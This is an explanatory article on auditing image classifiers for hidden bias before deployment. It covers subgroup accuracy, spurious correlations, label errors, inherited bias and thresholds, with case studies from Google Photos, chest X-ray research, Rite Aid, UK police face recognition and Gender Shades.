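# Auditing image classifiers for unexamined bias before deployment

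## What an image classifier is and how average accuracy hides bias

An image classifier is a model that takes an image and returns a score for each of a fixed set of labels, such as "cat" and "dog". Classifiers help hospitals screen scans, farmers monitor crops, and websites filter out pornography. Builders usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of test images it labels correctly. Accuracy is an average, so a classifier with high accuracy can still fail on a subgroup, meaning a set of images that share a describable property, such as images of darker-skinned women or of cars in snow.

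A classifier has a bias when its errors or scores differ systematically between groups of images and the task does not justify the difference. A skin-cancer classifier should give irregular moles higher scores than round ones, because irregularity is evidence of cancer. If it also gives higher scores to flash photographs, that is a bias. A bias is unexamined if no one has tested for it, even if someone could have guessed it. Unexamined biases can be larger than the ones people think to check. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares patient groups in the medical records with groups found by a search procedure, for classifiers that detect an enlarged heart. The widest accuracy gap, 26 percentage points, was in a subgroup found by the search. Among the groups in the records, Black patients had the largest disparity, with accuracy only 3 points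 below the average.

### How builders make a classifier

Most builders start from a network that someone else has already trained, because few people have enough images to train a large network from scratch (Chilamkurthy, 2017). Chilamkurthy's *Transfer Learning for Computer Vision Tutorial*, part of the documentation for the neural network library PyTorch, trains a classifier to tell ants from bees with about 120 training images of each. It starts with ResNet-18, a small network pretrained on ImageNet's 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. The network's last layer produces one score per ImageNet category, so the tutorial replaces it with a layer that has two outputs. Training on the insect images then adjusts either every weight in the network, which is called fine-tuning, or only the weights of the new layer. The best accuracy was 96.1% with fine-tuning and 94.8% with only the new layer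 trained. Each method took less than a minute on a graphics processor.

Builders who use Keras, another such library, can do both in turn. In *Transfer learning & fine-tuning*, Chollet (2020) trains a classifier to separate cats from dogs, using 9,305 training images and a pretrained network of 20.9 million parameters. The first stage trains only 2,049 of those parameters. The second unfreezes the rest and adjusts them in very small steps. *Image classification*, a guide from Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's downloadable models, uses the same method and 4,000 photographs to turn a pretrained vision transformer into a food classifier. In all of these cases, most of what determines how the classifier processes an image comes from an image collection that the builder did not assemble.

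### From pixels to a decision

When the finished classifier runs on one of the food photographs, it starts with a grid of pixels, each with three colour values. A preprocessing step resizes the photograph to 224 by 224 pixels and rescales the values, which leaves 150,528 numbers. The network turns these into 101 raw scores, or logits, one for each dish. Softmax then converts the logits into positive scores that add up to 1. The score for dish *k* is exp(*z_k*) divided by the sum of exp(*z_j*) over all the dishes, where *z* stands for a logit. For this photograph, "beignets" scored 0.32 and the runner-up, "bruschetta", scored 0.015. The program returns the dish with the highest score, "beignets", and would return the same word if that score were 0.99.

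For a yes-or-no question, the program compares one score with a decision threshold and counts the output as positive if the score is above it. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, from the documentation of the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, treats estimating a probability and choosing an action as separate problems. The library's default threshold is 0.5, which its developers call a poor fit for most uses. In their insurance example, the best threshold is about 0.02. Moving the threshold changes which images the classifier gets wrong but not the scores, so an error rate depends on both the classifier and the threshold.

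Software defaults can also shift the threshold without the builder noticing. TensorFlow's documentation lists a default threshold of 0.5 for the accuracy metric that Chollet uses. But Chollet's network outputs a raw logit, and the Keras source code compares that logit directly with 0.5. A logit of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−0.5)), or about 0.62, so the reported accuracy is based on a stricter cut-off than the probability of 0.5 that a reader of the code would expect.

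### What the training loop reports

The standard tools report very little by default. According to the current Keras 3 documentation, Keras' *Model training APIs*, the list of metrics starts empty, so a training run records only the loss. This is the number that training tries to reduce, and it measures how far the scores are from the correct labels. Builders typically add accuracy. Hugging Face's *Trainer* describes its training tool as a complete training and evaluation loop. According to Hugging Face's *Fine-tuning a model with the Trainer API*, the tool prints the training loss every 500 steps and does not evaluate the model until the builder switches evaluation on. Even then, it prints only the loss unless the builder supplies a function that computes something else. In the food guide, that function computes only accuracy.

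PyTorch users often write the training loop themselves or copy one. Chilamkurthy's loop prints loss and accuracy after each pass through the data and saves the version of the model with the best accuracy on the validation images. In the published run, passes 8 and 23 tied at 96.08%, and the loop kept the earlier version because only a strictly higher accuracy replaces a saved one. The two versions may have failed on quite different insects, but the output would not show this, and the loop selects on overall accuracy alone. The best of 25 results on the same images also tends to slightly overstate the model's accuracy. A fairer figure comes from a held-out set of labelled images, which the builder uses only for testing.

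Lightning AI's *Group Fairness* documents additional functions that compute true and false positive and negative rates for each group. These functions need a group number for every image, which ordinary training sets don't have. For example, each entry in the food dataset consists of an image and a label, and the insect tutorial takes its labels from folder names. A builder who wants results by group has to collect the group labels first.

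Published models have the same gap. Falconsai's *Fine-Tuned Vision Transformer (ViT) for NSFW Image Classification* is the model card, or public description, of a classifier that flags explicit images ("NSFW" stands for "not safe for work"). Users downloaded the classifier about 6.2 million times in one month of 2026. Falconsai reports an accuracy of 98.04%, and the speed figures on the card imply a test set of about 16,000 images, so about 314 errors. The card doesn't report how many of those errors were innocent photographs, or who was in them. The card for *nsfw-image-detector* on Hugging Face gives a loss, an accuracy of 93.2% and the words "More information needed" under both limitations and data. Guimard, D'Incà and colleagues (2025) point out in *Classifier-to-Bias* that many models have no card at all, so anyone who downloads one has to look for its weaknesses alone.

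### A worked example

Suppose a builder tests a classifier on 10,000 images, of which 9,600 belong to group A and 400 to group B.

| Group | Images | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,600 | 9,312 | 288 | 97.0% |
| B | 400 | 288 | 112 | 72.0% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,600 | 400 | 96.0% |

Overall accuracy weights each group's accuracy by its share of the test images: 0.96 × 97% + 0.04 × 72% = 96.0%. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the classifier does worst, is 72%, which is 25 points below the accuracy on group A. The classifier mislabels 3% of group A images and 28% of group B images, so an image from group B is more than nine times as likely to get the wrong label.

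Group B is so small that its accuracy barely affects the average. If the classifier got every image in group B wrong, overall accuracy would still be 93.1%. If the builder fixed the problem completely by raising group B's accuracy to 97%, the average would rise by only one point. Improving group A's accuracy by about one point would raise the average just as much, so a builder who selects models by average accuracy has no reason to prefer fixing group B.

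Gaps of this size occur in practice. *CIFA* (2026), an audit of face classifiers on subgroups that combine several attributes, found that a ResNet-50 network had 92.34% accuracy on the UTKFace dataset but 65.91% on its worst subgroup. On CelebA, another face dataset, the same type of network had 98.94% accuracy overall and 91.43% on the worst subgroup. The worst of many small subgroups will look bad partly by chance, so its accuracy needs more careful interpretation than an average does. Published gaps are comparable only when they are calculated the same way. *CIFA* subtracts the worst group's accuracy from the overall accuracy, which would make the gap in the table 24 points, while Guimard and colleagues compare each group with the mean of the others, which gives 25.

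Average accuracy is also a poor guide for choosing between versions of a classifier. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) compares ways of balancing the classes during training on two image and two text benchmarks. Apart from one method that discards data, average accuracy differed little between methods, while worst-group accuracy varied much more.

### Which errors do the harm

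Accuracy also combines two kinds of mistake, false positives and false negatives. The false positive rate is the share of actually negative images that the classifier wrongly flags as positive. The false negative rate is the share of actually positive images that it misses.

A content filter's false positives harm the people whose ordinary pictures it removes. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) ran three filters on photographs of people that contained nothing explicit, so every flag was a false positive. One filter flagged 7.5% of the photographs in a collection from the web, and its rate for women was 17.9 points higher than for men. Many of the women were playing sport, eating or posing for a camera. The study could not measure false negatives because it lacked properly annotated explicit images, and a filter may flag few innocent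 pictures because it also lets many explicit ones through.

In tumour detection, the false negative is the dangerous error. Scikit-learn's developers note that doctors will accept more false alarms because missing a cancer is far worse than ordering a further test. Lower accuracy for a group can hide a lower rate of missed cases. In the heart study, accuracy dropped 3 points for Black patients, but their true positive rate was 13 points above the average and their true negative rate was 5 points below it. The classifier missed a smaller share of the sick patients in this group and raised more false alarms among the healthy ones.

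### Unequal errors and irrelevant attributes

All the figures so far compare error rates between groups, which *Group Fairness Metrics* calls disaggregated analysis. A classifier is also biased if its score depends on something irrelevant, such as a person's skin tone in a photograph of a tool. The two kinds of bias often occur together, but either can occur without the other. If group B's photographs come from older phones and are blurrier, the classifier may err more often on group B even though editing skin tone alone would not change any score. Conversely, a classifier might add 0.05 to the score of anyone who wears glasses and still show equal error rates, because few test images score near the threshold.

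To compare error rates across groups, an auditor needs images labeled with the correct answer and the group. To measure the classifier's sensitivity to an attribute, the auditor instead needs pairs of images that differ only in that attribute, and can then compare the two scores without knowing the correct answer. Such pairs are rare among real photographs, which is largely why auditors use artificial ones.

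A generator is a model that makes images from random numbers, attribute settings or a text prompt. In a generative adversarial network, an older design, one network is trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real photographs, while the second is trained to distinguish them. The trained generator turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image. The same code gives the same image, a small change to the code usually gives a slightly different one, and some directions of change correspond to recognisable attributes such as age. Text-to-image diffusion models start from random noise and remove it in steps, guided by a written prompt. The noise and the model's training determine whatever the prompt doesn't specify. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) used two versions of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model, to make faces for testing gender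 classifiers, and found that the classifiers' errors varied with race. But generators have biases of their own. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) examines gender and skin-tone bias in the people that Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 produce from neutral prompts.

### What makes a test an audit

An audit is a test with a stated question, a fixed procedure and a recorded result that can stop a release. For the classifier in the table, the question might be whether the false negative rate in group B exceeds the rate in group A by more than five percentage points. The team would choose the test images, define each group and set the decision threshold before anyone sees a result, since it could otherwise adjust the threshold or redraw a group until the gap disappears. It would also record the exact version of the classifier, because retraining can change which images are misclassified.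 Someone would need the authority to hold the release if the gap were too wide.

Leu and colleagues audited three classifiers with a clear question and a fixed procedure, but their audit came after deployment. One classifier had already filtered a published dataset, and another was running inside Stable Diffusion 1.5, where it blacked out any picture it flagged.

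## How bias enters a classifier and causes harm in use

A builder can introduce bias at any step, from collecting the images to setting the decision threshold, and each step can look like good practice. The simplest cause is a shortage of images.

### Too few images of a group

A large network can memorise a few dozen images of a group without learning much that applies to new images of that group. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, measured this on Waterbirds, a dataset they made by placing photographs of birds on backgrounds of land or water. Of its 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land and only 56 show waterbirds on land. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with a method that concentrates on whichever group has the highest training loss, so the larger groups did not simply dominate training. Accuracy in the smallest group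 was still 15.4 percentage points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point lower in the largest.

To allow for this, they assumed that the gap between a group's training and test loss is C/√*n*, where *n* is the number of training images in the group and C is a constant that the builder tunes. Halving the gap therefore takes four times as many images. The rule is only a rough guide. Applied to accuracy, it would predict a gap about eight times as wide in the smallest group as in the largest, but the measured gap was fifteen times as wide.

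### Spurious correlations

A spurious correlation is a link between a label and an irrelevant feature that holds in the training data but may not hold in use. In the Waterbirds dataset, a rule that used only the background would classify the bird correctly in 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%). Training lowers the average loss, and relying on the background is a quick way to do that. The network can then memorise the other 240 images.

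CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, contains a similar but unplanned link between hair color and gender. The task is to tell blond hair from dark hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, and about 94% of the blond people are women. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on each dataset in three ways: with standard settings, with a much stronger penalty on large weights, and with training cut short. The table gives its accuracy on test images.

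| Training method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 97.3% | 60.0% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Training cut short | 93.8% | 6.7% | 94.6% | 25.0% |

With standard settings, the network correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training images in every group, so even a training log broken down by group would have looked fine. But it misclassified more than half of the blond men in the test images. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) repeated standard training and reports somewhat higher accuracy for the worst group, 70.7% on Waterbirds and 44.9% on CelebA, with average accuracies of 98.1% and 95.3%.

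These results are several years old, and many builders have since moved to vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text and can classify a picture by comparing it with written labels. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested CLIP, the best-known family of these models, on photographs of animals against usual and unusual backgrounds. CLIP models of several sizes lost accuracy on the unusual backgrounds, while networks trained on ImageNet lost much less. The researchers had chosen backgrounds that trouble CLIP, so the comparison suggests that CLIP relies on different shortcuts from the ImageNet networks, but it is weaker evidence that CLIP relies on more of them.

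Models that answer questions about images can also be misled by spurious correlations. For *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected mistakes by OpenAI's GPT-4o and turned them into 1,364 questions about 124 spurious correlations. The best of the 15 models they tested answered 37.1% correctly. Stronger models have appeared since, and because the questions were based on known mistakes, the scores don't measure how often such mistakes occur in ordinary use.

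### Wrong and inconsistent labels

A classifier learns to reproduce its training labels, including the annotators' mistakes. For *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022), Wu, Bezold and colleagues had two people independently label faces for 40 common attributes. The two agreed at least 95% of the time on only 12 attributes. For high cheekbones, pointed noses and oval faces, they agreed about as often as they would by chance. In CelebA itself, about 20% of the "mouth slightly open" labels were wrong, compared with about 2% of the "mouth not slightly open" labels.

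Labeling mistakes mostly add noise when they are spread evenly across groups, but they create a bias when they are more common in one group. Suppose annotators overlook a disease in 20% of the sick patients in group B and in none of those in group A. A classifier that copied the labels perfectly would miss 20% of the sick patients in group B, yet score 100% on a test labeled by the same annotators. Even the standard benchmarks have labeling errors. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports results on both the original Waterbirds dataset and a version with corrected labels.

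### Bias inherited from pretrained weights

Removing bias from the new training images does not remove it from the pretrained weights. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, use a linear classifier to explain why. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Each training step on an image changes the weights by some multiple of that image's pixel values. If there are fewer training images than pixel values in each image, some combinations of weights never change, and any bias in them survives. The PyTorch insect tutorial has far fewer images than each image has pixel values. The argument is exact only for linear classifiers, so the researchers also ran experiments on deep networks.

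To plant a bias, the researchers first added a small yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet and trained a ResNet-18 on the result. They then adapted the network to other tasks whose training images had no squares, and measured how often adding a square made the adapted classifier mislabel an image it had previously got right. Squares caused more errors in these classifiers than in ones adapted from a network trained on unaltered photographs, even when the researchers had altered only a small share of ImageNet. The effect was weaker when they fine-tuned every weight than when they retrained only the last layer. Adding squares at random to the new training images, so that a square did not predict the label, removed the bias when they fine-tuned every weight but not when they retrained only the last layer.

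Natural features gave similar results. The researchers trained a network to judge age on faces in which old people were mostly men and young people mostly women. They then retrained its last layer on equal numbers of men and women in each age group, but the network was still biased towards judging men as old.

Ordinary ImageNet weights carry biases that nobody added deliberately. Networks trained on ImageNet associate yellow circles with tennis balls and chain-like patterns with fences. Salman and colleagues pasted these shapes onto test images from CIFAR-10, which has no tennis ball or fence class. The shapes shifted the predictions of networks fine-tuned from ImageNet, but networks trained only on CIFAR-10 were not sensitive to them.

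### Equally accurate models with different failures

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the images and the starting values of new weights, so two runs can reach the same average accuracy but make different mistakes. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seed. The copies' accuracy was nearly identical on ordinary ImageNet photographs but varied many times as much on pixelated ones.

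Accuracy on the worst-performing subgroup can vary much more between training runs than average accuracy does. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* reports that, with standard training on Waterbirds, the spread was ±0.2 points for average accuracy and ±3.3 points for the worst group. On CelebA, the figures were ±0.1 and ±5.3. The difference is partly because the subgroups are small. The CelebA test set has only 180 blond men, so a single photograph changes their accuracy by more than half a point. Still, a builder who trains only once can't tell from the average whether that run's worst-group accuracy was unusually high.

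### Cropping, resizing and thresholds

The code that prepares images for the network can also treat groups differently. The PyTorch tutorial uses a common method for its test images, shrinking each photograph until the shorter side is 256 pixels long and then keeping the central 224 by 224 pixels. This keeps 77% of the area of a square photograph but 57% of an upright one with 4:3 proportions. The upright photograph loses 17% of its height at each end, which in a full-length portrait can include the head. Resizing also removes detail, so an animal 40 pixels wide in a photograph 4,000 pixels wide is only about 2 pixels wide after the whole picture shrinks to 224. If one group's photographs are more often upright or taken from further away, preprocessing removes more of the information in them.

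A single threshold gives unequal error rates whenever the groups' scores are distributed differently. Suppose a content filter gives innocent photographs an average score of 0.2 for group A and 0.3 for group B, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. At a threshold of 0.5, the false positive rates are 0.1% for group A and 2.3% for group B. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 raises them to 2.3% and 15.9%. The gap widens from about 2 percentage points to almost 14, but the ratio falls from 17 to 7. Someone who tracks only the ratio would conclude that the filter had become fairer.

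### Changes after release

A classifier can also become biased without any change to its weights when the people, places or cameras change. D'Amour and colleagues tested classifiers for diabetic eye disease on images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. Versions that performed similarly on the familiar cameras differed much more on the new one.

A classifier's accuracy on a group can also fall when the makeup of that group changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* changed the mix of species within the minority group of Waterbirds. Most of the existing methods it tested were designed to protect accuracy on the worst-performing group, but they lost a notable amount of it. One method that had slightly outscored the paper's own on the original data fell by about 34.7% after such a shift. A builder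 could therefore define the right groups and measure accuracy on them before release, but still have outdated figures a year later.

### Why a random held-out set passes the model

Builders usually make a held-out set from a random share of the images they have collected, so it has the same faults as the collection. A random fifth of the Waterbirds training images would be 959 images, about 11 of them showing waterbirds on land. A classifier with 60% accuracy on that group would get four or five of them wrong, and those errors would lower average accuracy by only half a point. The group's own accuracy, if calculated from 11 images, could be off by nearly 30 points in either direction.

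In images held out from the same collection, waterbirds would still mostly appear on water, so relying on the background would still raise the score. The same annotators would have labelled the training and held-out images, and the same code would crop them. A yellow circle absent from the training images would also be absent from the held-out images, and neither part would contain photographs from next year's camera. Sagawa and colleagues could detect the failure because they had recorded the background of every image and calculated accuracy for each combination of bird and background.

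### Google Photos

In June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend as gorillas. Google apologised and removed the label. When *Wired* tested the service in 2018 with tens of thousands of animal pictures, searches for gorillas, chimpanzees and monkeys returned nothing. *The New York Times* found in 2023 that the service still could not find gorillas. Two former Google employees told the newspaper that the training images had included too few Black people.

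Google appears not to have published any pre-launch results by skin tone. A test for this mistake would not have needed detailed labels, because any animal label on a photograph that shows only people is wrong. However, a tester would need about 3,000 photographs of the affected group to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of an error that occurs once in every 1,000 photographs. Average accuracy would not have helped, because it counts this mistake the same as confusing a spaniel with a terrier.

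### Chest X-rays

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on three large public collections of chest X-rays. They measured the underdiagnosis rate, the share of sick patients whom the classifiers labelled "no finding". In images from a Boston hospital, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women.

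These were research classifiers, so the study documents a risk and not an injury to any patient. The hospital records already contained age, sex, race and insurance, so a manufacturer could run the same kind of test before selling such a product. The result is harder to interpret because software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker replied in 2022 that labelling errors could produce similar gaps if the errors differed between groups. An auditor also cannot assume which group will have more missed cases, since the heart study found fewer than average among Black patients.

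### How face recognition differs

The other well-documented cases involve face recognition, which compares faces rather than assigning labels. A face-recognition system turns each face into a list of numbers and scores how similar that list is to those of stored faces. When police search for a suspect after a crime, the system returns the most similar stored images and an operator checks them, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science research office.

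Some lessons from face recognition carry over to image classifiers, because both turn an image into a score and act when the score is high enough. In both, error rates can differ between groups, depend on the threshold, and need to be measured in the conditions of use. Other problems are specific to face recognition. Searching a larger database gives more chances of a false match, so an error rate is meaningful only for a stated database size. A false match can also make a suspect of someone who is not in the submitted photograph but whose picture is on file.

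### Rite Aid

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of US stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other wrongdoing. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had not tested the system's accuracy before using it and had stored many poor-quality images. Over five days, the system produced more than 900 alerts for a single stored face, in more than 130 stores from New York to Seattle.

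The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes the consequences of Rite Aid's use of face recognition in its stores. Staff confronted customers, banned some from stores and searched an 11-year-old girl. Regulators found higher false positive rates in stores that served mostly Black and Asian communities. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a five-year ban on using the technology.

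Rite Aid could have measured its false alert rate before expanding the system by running a trial in a few stores and having staff record whether each alert was right. It could have found some of the errors even without labelled images, because alerts that placed one person in 130 stores across the country within five days could not all be right. Wrong matches can also harm people outside the groups with the highest error rates. The Federation also describes a more recent case in which a white grandmother from Tennessee spent nearly six months in jail because of a face-recognition result.

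### The UK police database

UK police forces run about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). Each search compares a photograph, often from a security camera, with about 19 million pictures of people in custody. The software came from Cognitec, which released that version in 2020 and has since updated it several times, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

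For *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, searched for 401 volunteers in a database of about 180,000 custody images, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. When a volunteer was in the database and the researchers set no threshold, the top match was correct in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. With only three errors, accuracy could hardly differ between groups.

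The differences appeared when the researchers searched for volunteers who were not in the database and set a threshold on the similarity score. In these 3,914 searches, any match above the threshold was a false positive. The table gives the false positive rate for each group at five thresholds, and its last row gives the share of correct matches found.

| Person searched for | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
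|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| Correct matches found, everyone | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

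At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black women produced a false match about 100 times as often as searches for White women. That ratio is imprecise because there were very few false matches for White women, but the difference between White volunteers and the other two ethnic groups was statistically significant. At 0.70, the ratio was only about 5, but the gap between the two women's groups was 57 percentage points, compared with 10 at 0.80. At 0.90, there were no false matches, but the groups differed in how often the software missed people who were in the database. It found 97.9% of the Asian volunteers in the database, 91.3% of the White volunteers and 86.9% of the Black volunteers.

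The laboratory also estimated who would appear as the top false match if the people searched for had the same mix of race and sex as the people police arrest. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 9% of these matches but account for about 1% of the arrests in the calculation. White men would make up 29% of the matches but account for 69% of the arrests. The actual shares would differ because the real database does not have equal numbers of each group. Its search images also vary more in quality than the volunteers' photographs, which affects the scores.

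The Home Office had earlier evidence of the problem. It upgraded the database search software in 2021, after US government tests had found large differences between groups in other face-recognition products. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the Home Office's own tests in 2022 found seven times as many correct matches as before, but also more false positives for women and uneven performance across racial groups. That same year, the National Physical Laboratory photographed its volunteers to test software from another supplier, NEC. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that this test found an imbalance between groups at lower thresholds. Running the same images through the database search software in 2022 could have revealed the disparity well before March 2024, when the Home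 Office received the laboratory's first findings.

According to Wilding and Boffey, police chiefs learned of those findings in September 2024 and raised the threshold. They reversed the decision the next month, after forces complained of fewer leads. The higher threshold had greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. That drop includes wrong suggestions as well as right ones, so it does not measure how many useful leads the police lost. Ministers learned of the bias in October 2024, according to *Police*, a Home Office minister's written answer to Parliament (Jones, 2026).

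The Home Office published the results in December 2025. The ICO, the data protection regulator, had heard of the bias only the week before, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Writing on behalf of the elected officials who oversee police forces, Preston, Lowe and colleagues said in *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report* that the technology had gone into use without adequate safeguards.

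In its *Summary*, the Home Office replied that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every possible match. It bought a new algorithm and asked the police inspectorate to investigate, while the police reissued their existing training and guidance. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, though the number of people police had questioned after a false match is unknown. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that an Idemia algorithm, which the Home Office intends to use in a new national service, found every correct match and produced no false positives in any group across a range of thresholds. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) sets out plans for legislation and an independent oversight body.

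### Essex Police

Essex Police used live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. The force said it would set its threshold at 0.6 or above to keep false positive rates fair across groups. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* explains that this number came from the laboratory's test of NEC's software, but Essex used Corsight's. Scores from different algorithms are not comparable, and the threshold used on the Corsight system was 55. The force listed 77 deployments, the last in August 2025. It then paused its use of the technology because of potential accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

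The National Physical Laboratory's evaluation of Corsight's software came out only in March 2026. The software recognised 89% of the people on the watchlist, with no statistically significant differences by gender or ethnicity. The false positive rate was 0.017% with 18,000 faces on the watchlist and 0.002% with 1,800.

University of Cambridge researchers tested the force's own system with paid actors in the first half of 2025. At the threshold of 55, it recognised 50.7% of the people on the watchlist. It was more likely to recognise men than women, and Black participants than those from other ethnic groups. False matches were extremely rare. The two tests may have covered different versions of the software, so it is unclear how much of the drop from 89% was due to street conditions.

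## Measuring errors on labelled groups

The most direct way to look for bias is to sort test images into groups and compare the classifier's error rates on each group. The chest X-ray study and the National Physical Laboratory's tests both did this, and any team that has group labels can do it in a few lines of code. The hard parts are getting the labels and knowing how far to trust an error rate based on few images.

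### From intended use to a table of error rates

The auditor first chooses which groups to compare, based on how people will use the classifier. For one that screens photographs of moles in a clinic, the auditor might group the images by skin type, sex, age, part of the body and camera model. Photographs of objects can be grouped too. In 2019, de Vries and colleagues sorted photographs of household objects by household income and found that commercial object-recognition services made more mistakes on items from poorer homes.

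Each test image needs two labels, one for the correct answer and one for the group. The correct answer should come from a better source than the training labels did, since otherwise the test repeats the annotators' mistakes. For a photograph of a mole, a biopsy result is better than a second opinion on the image. Errors in the group labels make gaps between groups look smaller. Suppose a classifier's true error rate is 5% in group A and 15% in group B, and one group label in ten is wrong. If the groups are the same size, the measured gap is 8 points instead of 10. If group B makes up only 4% of the images, most of the images labelled "B" really belong to group A, and the measured gap is less than 3 points.

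Next, the auditor runs the classifier and counts false positives and false negatives separately in each group. If the product will use a single decision threshold, the audit should use the same threshold for all groups. In the content-filter example, thresholds of 0.5 for group A and 0.6 for group B would give both groups a false positive rate of 0.1%, so the audit would show no gap even though the product, with its single threshold, would still have one. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) reports results with separate thresholds only for comparison with older work, and strongly discourages the practice because it makes models look fairer than they are.

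Error rates for single attributes can also hide a gap, so the auditor repeats the count for combinations of attributes. For example, a classifier tested on four equally large groups might have an error rate of 18% for both darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men, and 2% for both lighter-skinned women and darker-skinned men. The error rate would then be 10% for women, men, darker-skinned people and lighter-skinned people alike, and the gap would appear only in the combined groups.

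Finally, the team calculates a confidence interval for each group's error rate and compares the gaps between groups with a limit it set in advance.

### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known audit of this kind, tested commercial classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that judged whether a face was male or female. Existing test sets were poorly suited to comparing errors by skin type, because 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in another had lighter skin. So Buolamwini and Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They labelled skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to describe how skin reacts to sunlight, and a dermatologist made the final decision on each label. They counted types I to III as lighter and types IV to VI as darker.

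The table shows the share of faces each classifier got wrong in 2017. The last column shows results from August 2018, when Raji and Buolamwini tested the companies' updated products on the same photographs.

| Company | Lighter men | Lighter women | Darker men | Darker women | Darker women, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
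| IBM | 0.3% | 7.1% | 12.0% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

Microsoft's overall error rate was only 6.3%. Grouping people by both skin type and sex also mattered for Face++. It was about as accurate on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men, but its error rate was far higher for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned women, so neither skin type nor sex alone explained its errors.

One objection is that most of the darker-skinned politicians came from African parliaments and most of the lighter-skinned ones from European parliaments, whose official photographs might be better. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with the South African photographs, which included both groups and came from one source, and still found the disparity.

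All three companies had improved by the retest, which suggests that the gaps were avoidable. But the companies knew which benchmark to expect, so the retest may overstate how much their products improved on other photographs. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. Amazon's classifier misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%. Publicity about the first three companies' failures had evidently not led these two competitors to fix the same problem.

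### NIST's tests of face recognition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs ongoing tests of face-recognition software that companies submit. In 2019 NIST found that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates often differed by a factor of less than 3.

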